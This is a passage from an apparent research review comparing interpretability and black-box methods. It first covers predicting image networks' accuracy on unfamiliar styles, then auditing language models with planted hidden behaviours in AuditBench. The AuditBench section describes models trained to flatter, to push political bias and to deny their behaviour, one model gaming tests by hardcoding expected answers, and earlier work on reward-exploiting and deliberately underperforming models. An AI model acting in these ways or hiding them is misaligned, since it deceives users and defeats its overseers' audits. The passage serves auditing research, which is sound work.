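The circuit measures performed best, and ordinary accuracy on familiar images was the best of the competing measures that use outputs. On DomainNet, the largest dataset, Dependency Depth Bias was hardly better than accuracy on familiar images, though the comparison is loose because the two figures come from different sets of networks. The Circuit Shift Score also needs examples of unfamiliar images for calibration. On DomainNet it ranked the networks fairly well, but its estimates of their accuracy on unfamiliar images were off by 10 percentage points on average, about twice the error of estimates based on accuracy on familiar images.

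Banerjee and colleagues also counted how many networks someone would have to try, starting from the top of each predictor's list, before reaching the one that was best on cartoons. It took 5 tries with the Circuit Alignment Score, 7 with accuracy on familiar images, and 18 with a confidence-based method. The Circuit Alignment Score therefore saved two tries out of 48 compared with accuracy on familiar images.

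It is hard to tell from the study how much the circuits contributed, because the training objective alone seems to predict much of the result. Networks trained in the standard way did worst, those trained with invariant risk minimisation did best, and the other two kinds fell in between. In the bracket experiment, training settings alone predicted better than the internal signs for networks whose settings the researchers had already studied. Banerjee and colleagues do not include a predictor based on training settings alone in their comparison. They do report correlations of 0.89 to 0.96 when they hold the training method fixed and vary the design, and of 0.91 to 0.95 when they hold the design fixed, so the score doesn't depend entirely on either one.

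Banerjee and colleagues applied the activation-based measures to numerical summaries of the circuits, whereas researchers normally apply them to the activations themselves. The best of these measures scored 0.58 on PACS, from which they conclude that activations don't capture the important information. Because of how the measures were applied, the low scores are weak evidence against reading the late layers.

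The paper also contains a proof that the score's ranking approaches the true ranking as the number of image styles grows. The proof assumes that networks with higher accuracy on unfamiliar styles have higher scores on average. This assumption is what a user would want to know, and the evidence for it comes from the experiments. In practice, the number of styles matters a great deal. With only one familiar style, the correlation was between about 0.39 and 0.52, much lower than the correlation for familiar accuracy in the main comparison.

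### Auditors looking for a planted behaviour

In all these comparisons, the researchers supplied the question, but an auditor usually has to work without one. She must find out whether a model that behaves well in ordinary conversation does something unwelcome in circumstances nobody has described to her. To compare methods for this task, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and have investigators with different tools look for it.

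In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic employees. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that display it or on documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour, using either a milder or a stricter method.

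The investigator was itself a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one other tool. It could write 25,000 tokens and then make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any guess described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran every combination of target and tool 16 times.

With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools used only inputs and outputs. They prompted the target in unusual formats, such as having it continue plain text or write the user's side of a conversation. A helper model wrote many varied prompts. Three such tools raised the success rate to 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%.

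The tools that used the target's internals did less well. They included a model trained to describe activations in words, SAEs, and steering, which adds a direction to the activations to make the target more honest or more inclined to confess. For models trained on documents with the milder training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For those trained on conversations, they made almost no difference. For models with the stricter training, they lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points. Steering towards honesty had the lowest success rate, 22.3% overall, because the targets often admitted to faults they didn't have, which the investigator then pursued.

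Individual cases show that internal tools can help an investigator, and that a good prompt can match them. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when the conversation turned to particular laws. On one version of this model, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 run out of 16 using chat alone. An SAE showed features related to regulation and criticism of government, and by asking about those subjects the investigator succeeded in 8 runs. The investigator succeeded in 14 runs with the tool that describes activations in words, and in 15 with each of two prompting tools. None of the internal tools helped with the model that was positive only towards Anthropic's staff. When the investigator had that model write the users' messages, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led to success in 14 or 15 runs out of 16.

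Sometimes the investigator missed evidence that was available. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. The SAE revealed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator asked general coding questions and never tried an impossible problem.

### What the audits can and cannot settle

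Much of the prompting tools' success came from the helper model. Without it, the same ways of prompting succeeded in only 34.5% to 35.0% of runs, no better than chat. Sheshadri and colleagues gave none of the internal tools such a helper, and the helper's work didn't count towards the 25,000 tokens. Several of the internal tools also read the target's activations on just 50 general prompts, which may not have covered the subject that triggers the behaviour. A fairer comparison would let the helper choose the prompts on which the SAE reads the activations.

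Other features of the design probably favoured the internal tools. Training a model narrowly on one behaviour tends to leave clear traces in its activations, and a behaviour that developed gradually during ordinary training might be harder to see. How the behaviour was planted also affected the prompting tools. The most successful one, which asks for plain text, did best on models trained on documents, succeeding in more than 80% of runs. On models trained on conversations and given the stricter training against confession, no tool of either kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

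Earlier audits gave mixed results. Sheshadri and colleagues mention a 2025 game run by Marks and colleagues, in which three of four teams of people found a model's planted tendency to exploit flaws in how training scored its answers. In a game run by Taylor and colleagues, access to inputs and outputs was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. Minder and colleagues had a language model compare another model's activations before and after additional training. It identified the subject of that training significantly more accurately than investigators who only used prompts. This method needs a copy of the model from before the additional training, which an outside auditor may not have.

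### Where full tracing would have to compete

None of the internal methods in these comparisons traces a model's full computation. The counterfactual simulation uses one or two known variables, the image studies reduce an automatically extracted circuit to a number, and the AuditBench tools that read activations each work at a single layer. The results are therefore evidence about whether looking inside a model helps at all, but they do not show whether an analyst who traced the early layers would predict better than one who started from the middle.

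In a direct test, three teams would get the same network and the same number of hours. One would trace the network completely, another would use probes and interventions on its later layers, and the third would query it on any inputs except a withheld set. All three would then predict the network's answers to the withheld inputs, including the wrong ones.

The difficulty is choosing a network. If the network is small enough to trace completely, the team testing from outside can usually run almost every input, so the sealed set contains few inputs it hasn't already tried. No team has yet traced a language model completely. Networks that pick the largest number from a list may be a suitable compromise, because there are too many long lists to test them all, but researchers can still prove things about the networks.
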